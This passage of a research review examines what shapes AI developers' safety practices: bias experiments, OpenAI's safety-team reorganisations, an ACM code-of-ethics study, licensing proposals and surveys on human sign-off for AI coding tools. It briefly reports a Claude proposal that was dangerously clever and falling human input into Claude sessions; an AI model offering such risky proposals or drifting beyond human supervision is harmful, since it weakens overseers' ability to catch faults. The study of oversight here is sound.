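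Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to rewards, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. An hour spent working with good data also improves an algorithm more than an hour spent with bad data. A company that offers a bonus for fairer predictions without paying for better data will therefore probably get less for its money.

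The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less scattered rather than by reducing the tendency to misjudge one group. The guide reduced bias in the algorithms of engineers who understood it. But most engineers did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. This fits Larios-Vargas and colleagues' point that developers need the ability to act as well as a reason to do so. The four-page paper reports the size of the effect on effort but only the direction of its other results.

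The experiment also casts doubt on one step in the start-up surveys. Women, engineers from minorities and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias did not write less biased code. Hiring them may still help, because men tended to make the same errors as other men, and averaging the predictions of a man and a woman cancelled out some of those errors.

This experiment rewarded only accuracy on a representative population, so engineers who removed the bias could also expect a better grade or a bigger prize. None of them had to choose between a fairer algorithm and an earlier launch, the choice interviewees at real companies describe. The experiment shows that engineers respond to rewards when a fairer algorithm is also a more successful one, but it cannot show how large a reward they would need to accept a delay.

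### Separate safety teams and embedded ones

A company can also change its incentives by changing who safety staff report to. It can keep them on a separate team that reviews products before release, or put them on the teams that build the products.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists most of the changes. The company dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very powerful AI, closed in October 2024 when Miles Brundage left. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of making AGI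 benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader "chief futurist".

In July 2026, the same month as the disputed break-up of its preparedness team, OpenAI named Mia Glaese vice-president of research and safety and put her in charge of its safety teams.

These teams did different jobs, so not all of their closures are evidence against having separate safety teams. The superalignment team did long-term research and did not approve products. The 2026 changes matter more for launches because they affected the people who test models for dangerous abilities.

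Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the July change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The experience of ethics staff elsewhere partly supports his claim. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had worked in an ethics team that had no product of its own and had to find product teams willing to work with it. Another could not get proper access to a product and had to write special programs to collect its output. Staff who work beside the engineers hear about plans sooner and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. But embedding does not guarantee this, since one product manager inside a machine learning product group said that other teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

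Critics of OpenAI's change argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. In the retailer example, a tester who reported to the product manager would know that a bad result could cost the boss $40,000, while a tester in a separate team would have a boss with no such bonus. Putting one executive in charge of both research and safety could work well if the company judges her on both. There seems to be no public information about how OpenAI judges Glaese's performance, or whether delaying a launch for safety reasons would count against her.

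Whether embedding helps depends on how many faults the staff find and how many of those the company fixes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that embedded staff find 80 per cent of serious faults and persuade the company to fix half of them. A separate team finds only 50 per cent, but the company fixes 90 per cent of those because the team can block a launch. The company then fixes 40 per cent of all serious faults with embedded staff and 45 per cent with a separate team. If it fixed 60 per cent of the faults that embedded staff found, their total would rise to 48 per cent and embedding would work better. No lab seems to have published figures like these, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's reorganisations made its models safer.

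A company can combine arrangements. It could seat testers with the engineers but have a separate head of safety who decides the testers' pay and promotion and can delay a launch. This would keep most of the benefit of early access and end the product manager's control over the testers' careers. But it would cost more, and engineers might share less with colleagues who could stop their launch.

### Which of these effects have researchers measured?

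Only the two experiments by Cowgill and his co-authors can show cause and effect. They tested better data, reminders, technical guides, rewards for accuracy and the arguments managers hear, but not the incentive developers complain about most, which is that companies promote people for shipping on time. The evidence for that incentive comes entirely from interviews. It is plausible because people in several studies describe it independently, but nobody seems to have compared the promotions of developers who did safety work with those of similar colleagues who did not.

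The case for legal pressure is stronger because different kinds of evidence support it. Ethics staff and privacy practitioners both say it is what gets work done, and start-ups that had to adapt to the GDPR were 18 percentage points more likely to drop training data because of their principles. Each finding is weak on its own. The start-up survey had a very low response rate, and the interviewees may have overestimated the law's influence because it was their best argument. But these weaknesses are different, so they are unlikely to have produced the same result by chance.

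## Do codes of ethics and professional norms change what developers build?

Professional norms may influence developers even where no law or bonus does, and professions usually write these norms down in a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its first code in 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions.

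### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this question with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

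Participants then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions developers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. In one, the developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an official test. The table shows how many participants were willing to write software that evades a test.

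| | Saw the ACM code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The study could have missed a modest effect, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have given significant results. In a dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose one of the two actions, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not see it. With so many comparisons, though, one gap of that size could fairly easily arise by chance.

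The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a single reading of the ACM's code adds to a general statement like that. Developers whose colleagues regularly referred to the code might respond differently, but they are probably rare, since only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code.

Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they could see how their choices resemble notorious ones. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about the harm software can do.

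### Why answering a dilemma differs from facing one

Anyone reading a written dilemma knows they face a moral choice, but at work the same choice may look like just another task. The participants also had only two options and nothing to lose, while a real lead developer could consult a lawyer or suggest a compromise, and might annoy the boss by doing so. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not behaviour. They had first tried interviewing people about their own ethical decisions, but people were uncomfortable discussing these face to face.

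This makes the null result more discouraging in one respect, because a developer risks nothing by giving the right answer on a questionnaire. A code that does not change even these answers seems unlikely to change what a developer does just before a launch. But a code can also help in a way that a questionnaire cannot measure. A developer who already knows what is right can show the code to a manager as a reason for refusing, which makes the refusal look less like personal stubbornness. In a press release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill called maintaining the ACM's code "an admirable thing" and asked what else the profession could do.

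Research outside computing suggests that a code's effect depends partly on enforcement. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies and found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The company in McNamara and colleagues' study was fictional, and nobody was going to enforce the ACM code there.

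### What developers said in 2019 and 2024

In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI, including a healthcare software firm and a large vehicle company. All six agreed that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but said that their AI development practices did not take it into account. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently and colleagues may decide that it is irrelevant to their work. A development lead thought the debate about AI ethics mattered mainly to companies like Google.

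The interviewees shared some of the ethicists' concerns, though they didn't call them ethics. For example, all five companies worried about whether their own developers could see how a system worked, but only three had clearly done anything about it.

Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of them. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The interviewee who worked on medical AI said the rules were so clear that the team thought about ethics "even less". Patients may be just as safe if developers follow good rules without thinking about them, but those developers are badly prepared for harms the rules do not cover.

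Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. About three-quarters had professional experience of developing AI. Of these, 68 per cent said they always or often considered AI ethics principles in their work, and 12 per cent said they rarely or never did. Sixty per cent of the managers said their company had ethics guidelines for AI, and the same share said it trained employees in AI ethics.

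The two studies asked different questions, so comparing them does not show that developers became more ethical. Vakkuri and colleagues asked about companies' practices, while Baldwin and colleagues asked people recruited online how often they personally considered ethics. "Considering" a principle may mean only thinking about it briefly, and people tend to exaggerate their good habits.

The survey's figures are lower for activities that leave a record. Only 56 per cent of the requirements analysts, who write down what a system must do, always or often included ethics in their requirements documents, and almost a quarter rarely or never did. About half of the managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics principles. Guidelines and courses seem to have become common, and few of the developers surveyed in 2024 would have said that ethics had no place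 in their work, but it is much less clear that their products changed as a result.

Baldwin and colleagues also found that job role accounted for 15.5 per cent of the variation in how often people considered the ethical principles, but only 2.9 per cent of the variation in how well they knew them. The researchers infer that the norms of a role or organisation influence behaviour more than knowledge does. This is plausible, but roles also differ in their tasks, deadlines and authority, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these from those of norms. On both measures, most of the variation was between people in the same role.

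Years of experience did not predict how often people considered ethics, but familiarity with laws and official frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, did. With both measured on five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity was associated with a score about a third of a point higher for considering ethics. Learning about the rules may prompt developers to think about ethics, or developers who already care may be more likely to read the rules. If the first explanation is right, a course on the law might do more to encourage developers to consider ethics than a course on general principles.

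### How a concern gets lost

Developers may care about ethics and still build systems that ignore their concerns. To study how this happens, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026 who were involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, so indifference is a less likely explanation there than at an ordinary technology company.

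Some concerns disappeared because people barely noticed them. One interviewee searched visa, travel and financial records for signs of trafficking. When the researchers asked whether using demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee had almost nothing to say.

Other people noticed a concern but decided something else mattered more. An investigator who worked with dark-web data was willing to exploit personal information "regardless of any repercussions" if it helped uncover abuse. Another interviewee, who had built tools for police and border agencies, put privacy first and accepted that investigators would learn less from a system that did not identify individuals. Both wanted to stop trafficking, and a principle such as "respect privacy" would not have settled their disagreement.

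Some interviewees knew what they wanted to do but lacked the means. A researcher building a tool to detect forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people who would use it. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts, and the researcher eventually lost motivation. By contrast, a team at a research institute had what one member called the "luxury of time" to do fieldwork. The team decided not to collect workers' photographs, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great.

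Even when developers act on a concern, their work may not last or be widely adopted. One interviewee described tools that nobody maintained after the staff responsible for them left. Another, who objected that the usual categories treated only women and children as highly vulnerable, designed a new way to assess vulnerability, but few organisations adopted it.

Developers at an organisation that ran a support chatbot assumed that an abuser might be watching the user's screen, and they built lasting features to address this concern. The chatbot has a quick-exit button, requires no account and resets a conversation after two hours without activity.

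Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on interviews and did not watch anyone develop a system, and their sample of 14 people in an unusual field cannot show how common each problem is. But their account helps explain why a code of ethics might achieve so little. A code might help the interviewee who had not thought about profiling, but it could not give the researcher with the fellowship more time or money. Their interviewees discussed ethics in far more detail than those of Vakkuri and colleagues had in 2019, but many still could not act on their beliefs.

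### How developers learn what colleagues expect

Most developers seem to learn about responsible AI after they start work. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build AI products and 24 who develop training for them, across 16 organisations. Few of the interviewees had learned about ethics in computer science courses. The researchers also cite an analysis of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning, in which only 12 per cent of syllabuses mentioned an ethics topic.

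Many of the interviewees had taught themselves, by searching their company's internal material or following researchers on social media. They also learned from colleagues, which is how professional norms usually spread. One interviewee said that software engineers improve by learning from people with decades of experience. A newcomer whose senior colleagues always ask about privacy will probably learn to ask too. Another interviewee mentioned team leads who shut everyone down, which teaches newcomers to keep quiet.

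Formal training often focuses on what is easy to teach and mark. Courses taught staff to calculate whether a model performs worse for one group of people than another, or to complete the company's review process. One trainer said that employees knew their company had AI principles but could not name any. Companies wanted training that large numbers of staff could finish quickly, and one trainer considered making a five-minute video. Many learners wanted simple instructions, although the trainers thought that AI ethics often has no single right answer.

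In interviews by Madaio and colleagues, trainers found it hard to teach people how to raise a concern with a manager, and learners wanted help with this. Developers need to know how to persuade a manager to delay a launch as well as how to measure bias. The average developer probably knows even less than these interviewees, because the researchers chose people with some experience of responsible AI.

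### "Not my role"

Developers also learn at work which problems are their responsibility. Strümke and colleagues quote an earlier study's observation that developers often believe "ethics is someone else's problem". A technology developer in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study said the "applicator" of a technology is responsible for ethical questions, because its creator cannot know how people will use it. The dark-web investigator left the final judgement to the courts. A manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said the company built what clients wanted and could not control how they used it.

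An interviewee in a study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups said, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule." Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) cite this remark in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* as an example of how little professional ethics influences some software companies.

Some division of responsibility is sensible. A privacy lawyer usually understands privacy law better than an engineer does, and Strümke and colleagues do not want developers to decide alone what is ethical. But passing on responsibility fails when the person who receives it cannot do the checking.

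Suppose a developer builds a tool that scores job advertisements for signs of forced labour. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research showing that commonly proposed signs also appear in ordinary advertisements for migrant workers. A police officer who sees only the score cannot know this. The developer expects the officer to use judgement, while the officer assumes the developer chose reliable signs, so innocent employers and workers come under suspicion.

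Responsibility can get lost inside a company in the same way. Baldwin and colleagues asked managers who was primarily responsible for following ethics principles and let them choose more than one answer. 64 per cent named the AI development team and 64 per cent named upper management. When two groups are responsible, both may check a system, or each may wait for the other to act.

Strümke and colleagues suspect that developers disown ethical problems because their jobs depend on employers who may not want them solved. Few people want a duty they could be blamed for neglecting but have no power to carry out. If this is right, telling developers that ethics is part of their role will achieve little unless they also get the authority to delay or change a product. The developer who assigned ethics to the "applicator" still cared, and later wished they had found a customer who would have kept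 the tools in use.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleading because principles work in medicine only with the support of four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the broad aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put those patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. For example, a company that makes a hiring tool owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the job applicants the tool rejects are not its customers.

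Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to stricter standards. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' human experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. The American Medical Association first published a code in 1847, and its current version gives detailed advice on many kinds of treatment and technology. The codes of the ACM and the engineering society IEEE are short and theoretical by comparison.

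Doctors can use tested methods, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases, to turn principles into decisions. A developer asked to make a hiring tool "fair" must first decide what fairness means. It could mean selecting the same share of male and female applicants, or making mistakes at the same rate for both groups, and a tool may be unable to do both. Mittelstadt points out that people disagree about such concepts for political and moral reasons, so a principle that everyone accepts may only hide the disagreement.

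Finally, medicine can enforce its rules by withdrawing licences, while the ACM and IEEE can only expel a member.

Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also face financial pressure and that medical ethics has not prevented every abuse, but he argues that strict regulation keeps hospitals from putting money before patients. His comparison with medicine is partly out of date, because laws in the EU and California now hold companies responsible for some risks from AI. But those laws do not make AI development a profession, and most developers still have no personal duty to the people their systems affect.

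A comparison between two occupations cannot show which of the four differences matters most. Enforcement has the strongest case because the meta-analysis of codes separately supports it. Corrêa and colleagues also emphasise enforcement, arguing that bioethics succeeded mainly because its debates led to laws and to professional councils that regulate health workers. In the collection of AI guidelines they discuss, 98 per cent offered only non-binding guidance. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

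### Licences and professional registers

Strümke and colleagues propose making AI development a licensed profession, which they see as the way to free developers from having to choose between their jobs and their ethics. Anyone developing a medium- or high-risk AI system would need a licence. A national organisation would keep a register of developers and maintain a code of conduct, and developers who broke the code could lose their licences.

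An employer would then gain little by firing a developer who refused to break the code, because any registered replacement who broke it would risk their career. Unlike the code in the 2018 experiment, this one would work even on developers who had no interest in ethics, if they wanted to keep their licences.

Deciding who would need a licence is hard. A team that builds an AI system may include statisticians, designers and doctors, some of whom already follow another profession's rules, as well as self-taught programmers who belong to no profession. Companies could avoid a narrow definition by giving the work to people with other job titles, while a broad one might require even the data workers who rate chatbot answers to hold a licence. Mittelstadt adds that investigators can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person, which would make it difficult to decide whose licence to withdraw.

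Licensing would also make it harder to enter the occupation. Exams and fees would keep out some capable people, especially those who taught themselves or cannot afford a long course, and existing developers could use the rules to limit competition for their jobs. This drawback is difficult to avoid because the same barrier protects the developer who refuses. A cheap exam open to anyone, with no degree requirement, would keep out fewer capable people without removing that protection.

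Employers would keep much of their power. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology companies could fund the professional organisations and influence their codes, or that rival organisations could publish conflicting codes. A single register set up by law would reduce the risk of conflicting codes but not the risk of company influence. Mittelstadt doubts that rules for individuals are enough, because employers will always constrain what developers can do, and he wants ethical standards for companies as well.

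A code of ethics is most useful against obvious wrongs. But many disputes at work are about how much testing a system needs, and a manager may find another registered developer who sincerely thinks it needs less.

A company could also move the work to a country without a register, which would be easy if it already has offices in several countries. Developers at home might then lose their jobs because of a rule meant to protect them. A government could respond by requiring a registered developer to approve every high-risk system sold in the country, wherever the company built it. But a developer who approves a system built by a distant team may know little about it, and the approval could become a formality.

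Mittelstadt suggests first licensing developers of higher-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. This would reduce most of these problems, because fewer people would need a licence and a police force could demand registered developers from any supplier, including a foreign one. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a licence makes AI developers more willing to refuse unethical work, and Strümke and colleagues accept that professional codes may have less effect than they expect. If some police forces adopted the requirement before others, researchers could compare how often suppliers' developers reported problems and how many faults the police found after buying the systems.

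## Do developers whose work is being automated want more human control over AI?

A rule that only registered developers may approve high-risk systems would protect the public and guarantee those developers some work. Many developers now want AI coding tools to change nothing until a person has signed off, a less formal safeguard with the same two effects. These tools write, test and fix code, so developers have a personal stake in how much of their work is automated. Someone who insists on human sign-off may be worried about mistakes, enjoy the work, or want to keep the salary.

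### Where Microsoft's developers draw the line

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey of Microsoft developers in *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and analysed 448, after removing incomplete or careless ones and 412 whose written answers had almost no content. Each developer picked the two or three kinds of work they did most, then described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle.

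Three language models rated the answers, which covered 1,535 tasks, on a five-level scale by the most AI autonomy the developer would tolerate. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models.

| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| 2 | Makes suggestions | Decides and does the work |
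| 3 | Produces the work | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| 4 | Decides and acts | Can veto the result |
| 5 | Decides and acts | Little or nothing |

The median answer was level 3, with 74 per cent of answers at level 3 or below, 10 per cent at level 4 and 16 per cent at level 5. Most of these developers were therefore happy for AI to do the work, provided it waited for their approval.

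Developers' willingness to give AI more autonomy depended heavily on the kind of work. The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were about two-thirds lower for mentoring, communication and learning than for writing code, and 58 per cent lower for design and planning. One developer who did not want AI to mentor people wrote, "Relationships are important". For testing, code review and security, the odds were 67 per cent higher than for writing code.

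That last result is a little worrying, because these are the tasks closest to safety practice. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest developers see less risk in handing over work that already involves checking. Most developers still wanted the final say, but if one AI tool writes the code and another tests it, their approval may be the only human check left.

### Letting AI act and letting it decide

Two points on the scale matter most. Between levels 2 and 3, AI moves from advising to producing the work, which Choudhuri and colleagues call the action boundary. Between levels 3 and 4, the developer's approval becomes optional, which they call the decision-making boundary. Crossing the decision-making boundary is the bigger step for safety, because below it a person must at least approve the work before it takes effect.

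Developers also rated their tasks on four qualities: value (how important the task is to the project and to their own goals), identity (how far they identify with the task and enjoy it for its own sake), accountability (how responsible they feel for the outcome), and demand (how much mental effort the task takes). The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary changed when a rating was one standard deviation higher. A figure below 1 means developers were less willing to cross, and bold figures are statistically significant.

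| | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Identity | 0.89 | **0.78** |
| Accountability | **0.82** | 0.91 |
| Demand | 0.97 | **1.20** |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 | **1.29** |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 | **1.46** |

These effects are modest. A developer with a 26 per cent chance of letting AI decide (the overall share of answers above level 3) would have about a 22 per cent chance if they identified more strongly with the task, and about a 30 per cent chance if the task were more demanding.

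Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that whether developers let AI act depends on how accountable they feel for the work, while whether they let it make decisions depends on how much they identify with the work and how demanding it is. One developer who felt accountable for a design welcomed feedback from AI but did not want it to "handle" any of the work. Another, who loved coding, did not want to give AI a design and have it write everything.

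The evidence for this division is weaker than it looks, because accountability and identity both lowered the odds at both boundaries and their ranges of plausible values overlap a lot. At the decision-making boundary, the true figure for accountability could be as low as 0.76, which would make it as important as identity. The four ratings, the developers' traits and the kind of work together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the level of autonomy developers accepted. Adding unmeasured differences between individual developers raised this to 49 per cent, so the level they accepted depends heavily on personal differences that the survey did not capture.

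Fear of losing their jobs may partly explain the developers' refusals, but the study did not measure it. The respondents also all worked for one company, which sells AI coding tools and encourages its staff to use them. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that this encouragement makes the refusals more believable, since it gave developers more reason to sound enthusiastic.

### Using AI tools is different from checking them

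Surveys about AI adoption are weak evidence of developers' support for safety practices. A developer can use AI all day and still insist on approving every change, while someone who refuses to use it because they love writing code may skip the security test.

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and had staff measure their own use against a "maturity model". In 21 interviews, the researchers found little opposition to AI, but they found anxiety about being accountable for its output and a sense of losing a craft. Some staff, who wanted to use AI but also to have control over it, responded by checking its work more carefully or practising skills they no longer needed every day.

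Support for human sign-off is also narrower than support for AI safety in general. Approving a coding tool's changes protects the product from bad code, but it does not test whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. The Microsoft survey did not ask about such tests.

### Caution, craft or self-protection?

Developers might want human sign-off out of caution, because they doubt that the AI's work is good enough. They might also want it for the sake of craft, because they care about doing the work themselves and doing it well, or for self-protection, because they want to remain necessary and perhaps to avoid blame.

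Asking people who could gain from replacing workers is one way to judge how much self-protection matters. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026. The survey asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, for work randomly described as either simple and standardised or requiring judgement. The managers then said how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, and how important it was for a person to review the AI's output.

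Managers were less willing to replace a junior with AI when the work was complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. But they rated human review at 4.32 out of 5 even for simple work, and about 0.15 points higher for complex work. Most respondents to this survey are chief executives or board members, who have little reason to protect junior jobs, so they probably want review because they expect AI to make mistakes. However, their answers had no consequences for them, and a manager facing a deadline might care less about review.

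The German survey also shows that human review does not necessarily protect jobs. Among firms that needed junior staff, 31 per cent expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors over the next two years, and only 5.5 per cent expected an increase. A firm can keep review and still cut jobs by having a few experienced people check what AI produces.

Workers mention AI's mistakes more often than job losses. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of US workers in many occupations, doubts about AI's accuracy, reliability or ability made up 45 per cent of the fears workers expressed about automation, and fear of replacement made up 23 per cent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covered tasks at home and at work, found that people with greater trust in AI had roughly three times the odds of wanting more automation. Both results are consistent with people wanting control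 because they are cautious about AI. But admitting to fear for one's own job may be more embarrassing than criticising a machine, so some people may cite AI's flaws instead.

Experienced developers' reasons for wanting control also combine caution with care for their craft. Huang (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 of them using AI agents and surveyed another 99. The developers valued the extra speed but kept control of design and implementation because they insisted on good software. A developer with high standards will often want to do the work personally and will also notice more of the AI's faults, so observation alone can't easily separate care for the craft from caution about AI.

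An experiment could distinguish the three motives. Researchers could randomly vary one fact they tell developers, then ask how strongly the developers support human sign-off. Each motive predicts a different response to the change.

| What changes | Caution | Craft | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns out to make far fewer mistakes | Support falls | Little change | Little change |
| The employer guarantees everyone's job for five years | Little change | Little change | Support falls |
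| An outside team does the reviewing | Little change | Support falls | Support falls |

Most people would probably show a mixture. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and a hypothetical job guarantee might not convince anyone. A company that actually offered a guarantee to some teams before others would provide better evidence.

### What Anthropic's engineers keep for themselves

Engineers at a frontier lab help build the tools that may replace them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. Respondents said they used the company's model, Claude, in about 60 per cent of their work, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. That share is probably out of date, since models have improved greatly, but the reasons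 they gave are still informative.

Staff handed over tasks when they could easily check the result or when a mistake would not matter much. They also handed over boring tasks and kept the ones that excited them, which suggests that both caution and attachment to their craft shaped what they delegated. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 per cent of the work Claude helped with. They mostly kept high-level design for themselves, but several said the limit on what they would delegate kept changing.

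Some feared for their future. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another expected that AI would eventually do everything and make many people irrelevant. Anthropic does not report whether these people wanted more human control than their colleagues did.

One engineer said "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about personal skills. Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision", because engineers need coding skills to notice when Claude is wrong but may lose those skills if Claude does most of the coding. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, which only someone experienced would have recognised as a problem. Some staff occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice.

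Anthropic's records show that people stepped in less often. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2. The number of times a person gave input fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This may have been reasonable, since the model had improved, but the figures don't show whether staff caught the remaining faults. The survey was not anonymous, and the company acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated how much Claude helped them.

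### Career worries

Many developers outside the labs have similar fears. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Fifty-five worried about whether software development would remain a viable career, and 21 worried about how beginners would enter it or advance. Twenty-nine saw AI as an opportunity or had no such concerns. The survey asked specifically about concerns and stress, and 102 of the respondents came from a paid online panel, so these numbers are not a reliable measure of how common the fears are.

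Some answers suggest that developers may want control over AI because they remain responsible for the work, even if their jobs are secure. Twenty-two people said AI had reduced their ownership of the work or their control over it while leaving them responsible. One developer was "still responsible for the consequences of that code" but had much less control over it. People in that position have good reason to want the power to reject a change.

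Students who expect to become developers also worry, though fairly mildly. The 28 computing students in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* rated their career stress from AI at 4.54 out of 7 on average, where 4 is neutral. Only 11 chose 5 or higher. International students felt extra pressure because they needed a job to stay in Canada.

The students' main response was to learn more AI. They scored 4.82 for having gained new skills in their field, or wanting to, and 3.21 for having left the field or considered leaving it. This makes sense because one student cannot slow automation down but can try to benefit from it. A student who has spent two years becoming good at directing AI may later have little interest in rules that limit its use. Neither of these studies asked whether people with greater career worries wanted more human control,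 so a link between the two remains a guess.

### Looking as if you are in control

People may also resist AI's advice because of what others will think of them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 freelancers in the United States sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would rate them, and the best would get more work at double the pay. Almog told a random group that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

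When the specialist could see their reliance on AI, the freelancers followed its recommendation 26.2 per cent of the time instead of 30.5 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. This happened even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track records did not help.

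Their fear was realistic. When Almog later had returning freelancers rate one another, they penalised reliance on AI even though their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they ended up with. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a freelancer's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong. The freelancers seemed to worry most about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement.

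In this experiment, more human control made the work worse. A developer who overrules an AI tool in front of a manager may similarly be protecting a reputation, and may make the product worse by doing so. But some software companies want their staff to use more AI, and a developer there may look bad for rejecting the AI's work. De Souza Santos and colleagues mention "tokenmaxxing", in which staff visibly use more AI to impress such an employer. The freelancers were also labelling images for an unfamiliar client, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a team of engineers.

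### Workers who train their replacements

Data workers have the most direct reason to fear automation, because companies use their judgements to teach models to make the same judgements. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, a larger share than believed they were training it to replace their own. Seventy-four per cent also worried about disinformation, 54 per cent about surveillance and 47 per cent about the use of AI to suppress free speech. These figures do not show whether the people who feared replacement also worried about disinformation.

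Some of the Google raters who lost their work in 2025 feared they had trained the systems that replaced them, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Google had been developing a model to rate AI answers, although it was unclear whether that model was ready to take over. Many of the raters instead attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay. Two filed complaints with the US labour board. Both automation and the pay dispute could have contributed, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

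Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor. Within about a week, the model had learned her corrections and she no longer needed to make them. She came to think her job was making AI "more of a monster", and left to work in sales.

Raters are the human check, so a company that replaces them with a model removes a safeguard as well as a job. But keeping them does not guarantee careful checking. Human Resources Director also cites a rater for Google's AI whose time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15.

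### How automation can weaken oversight

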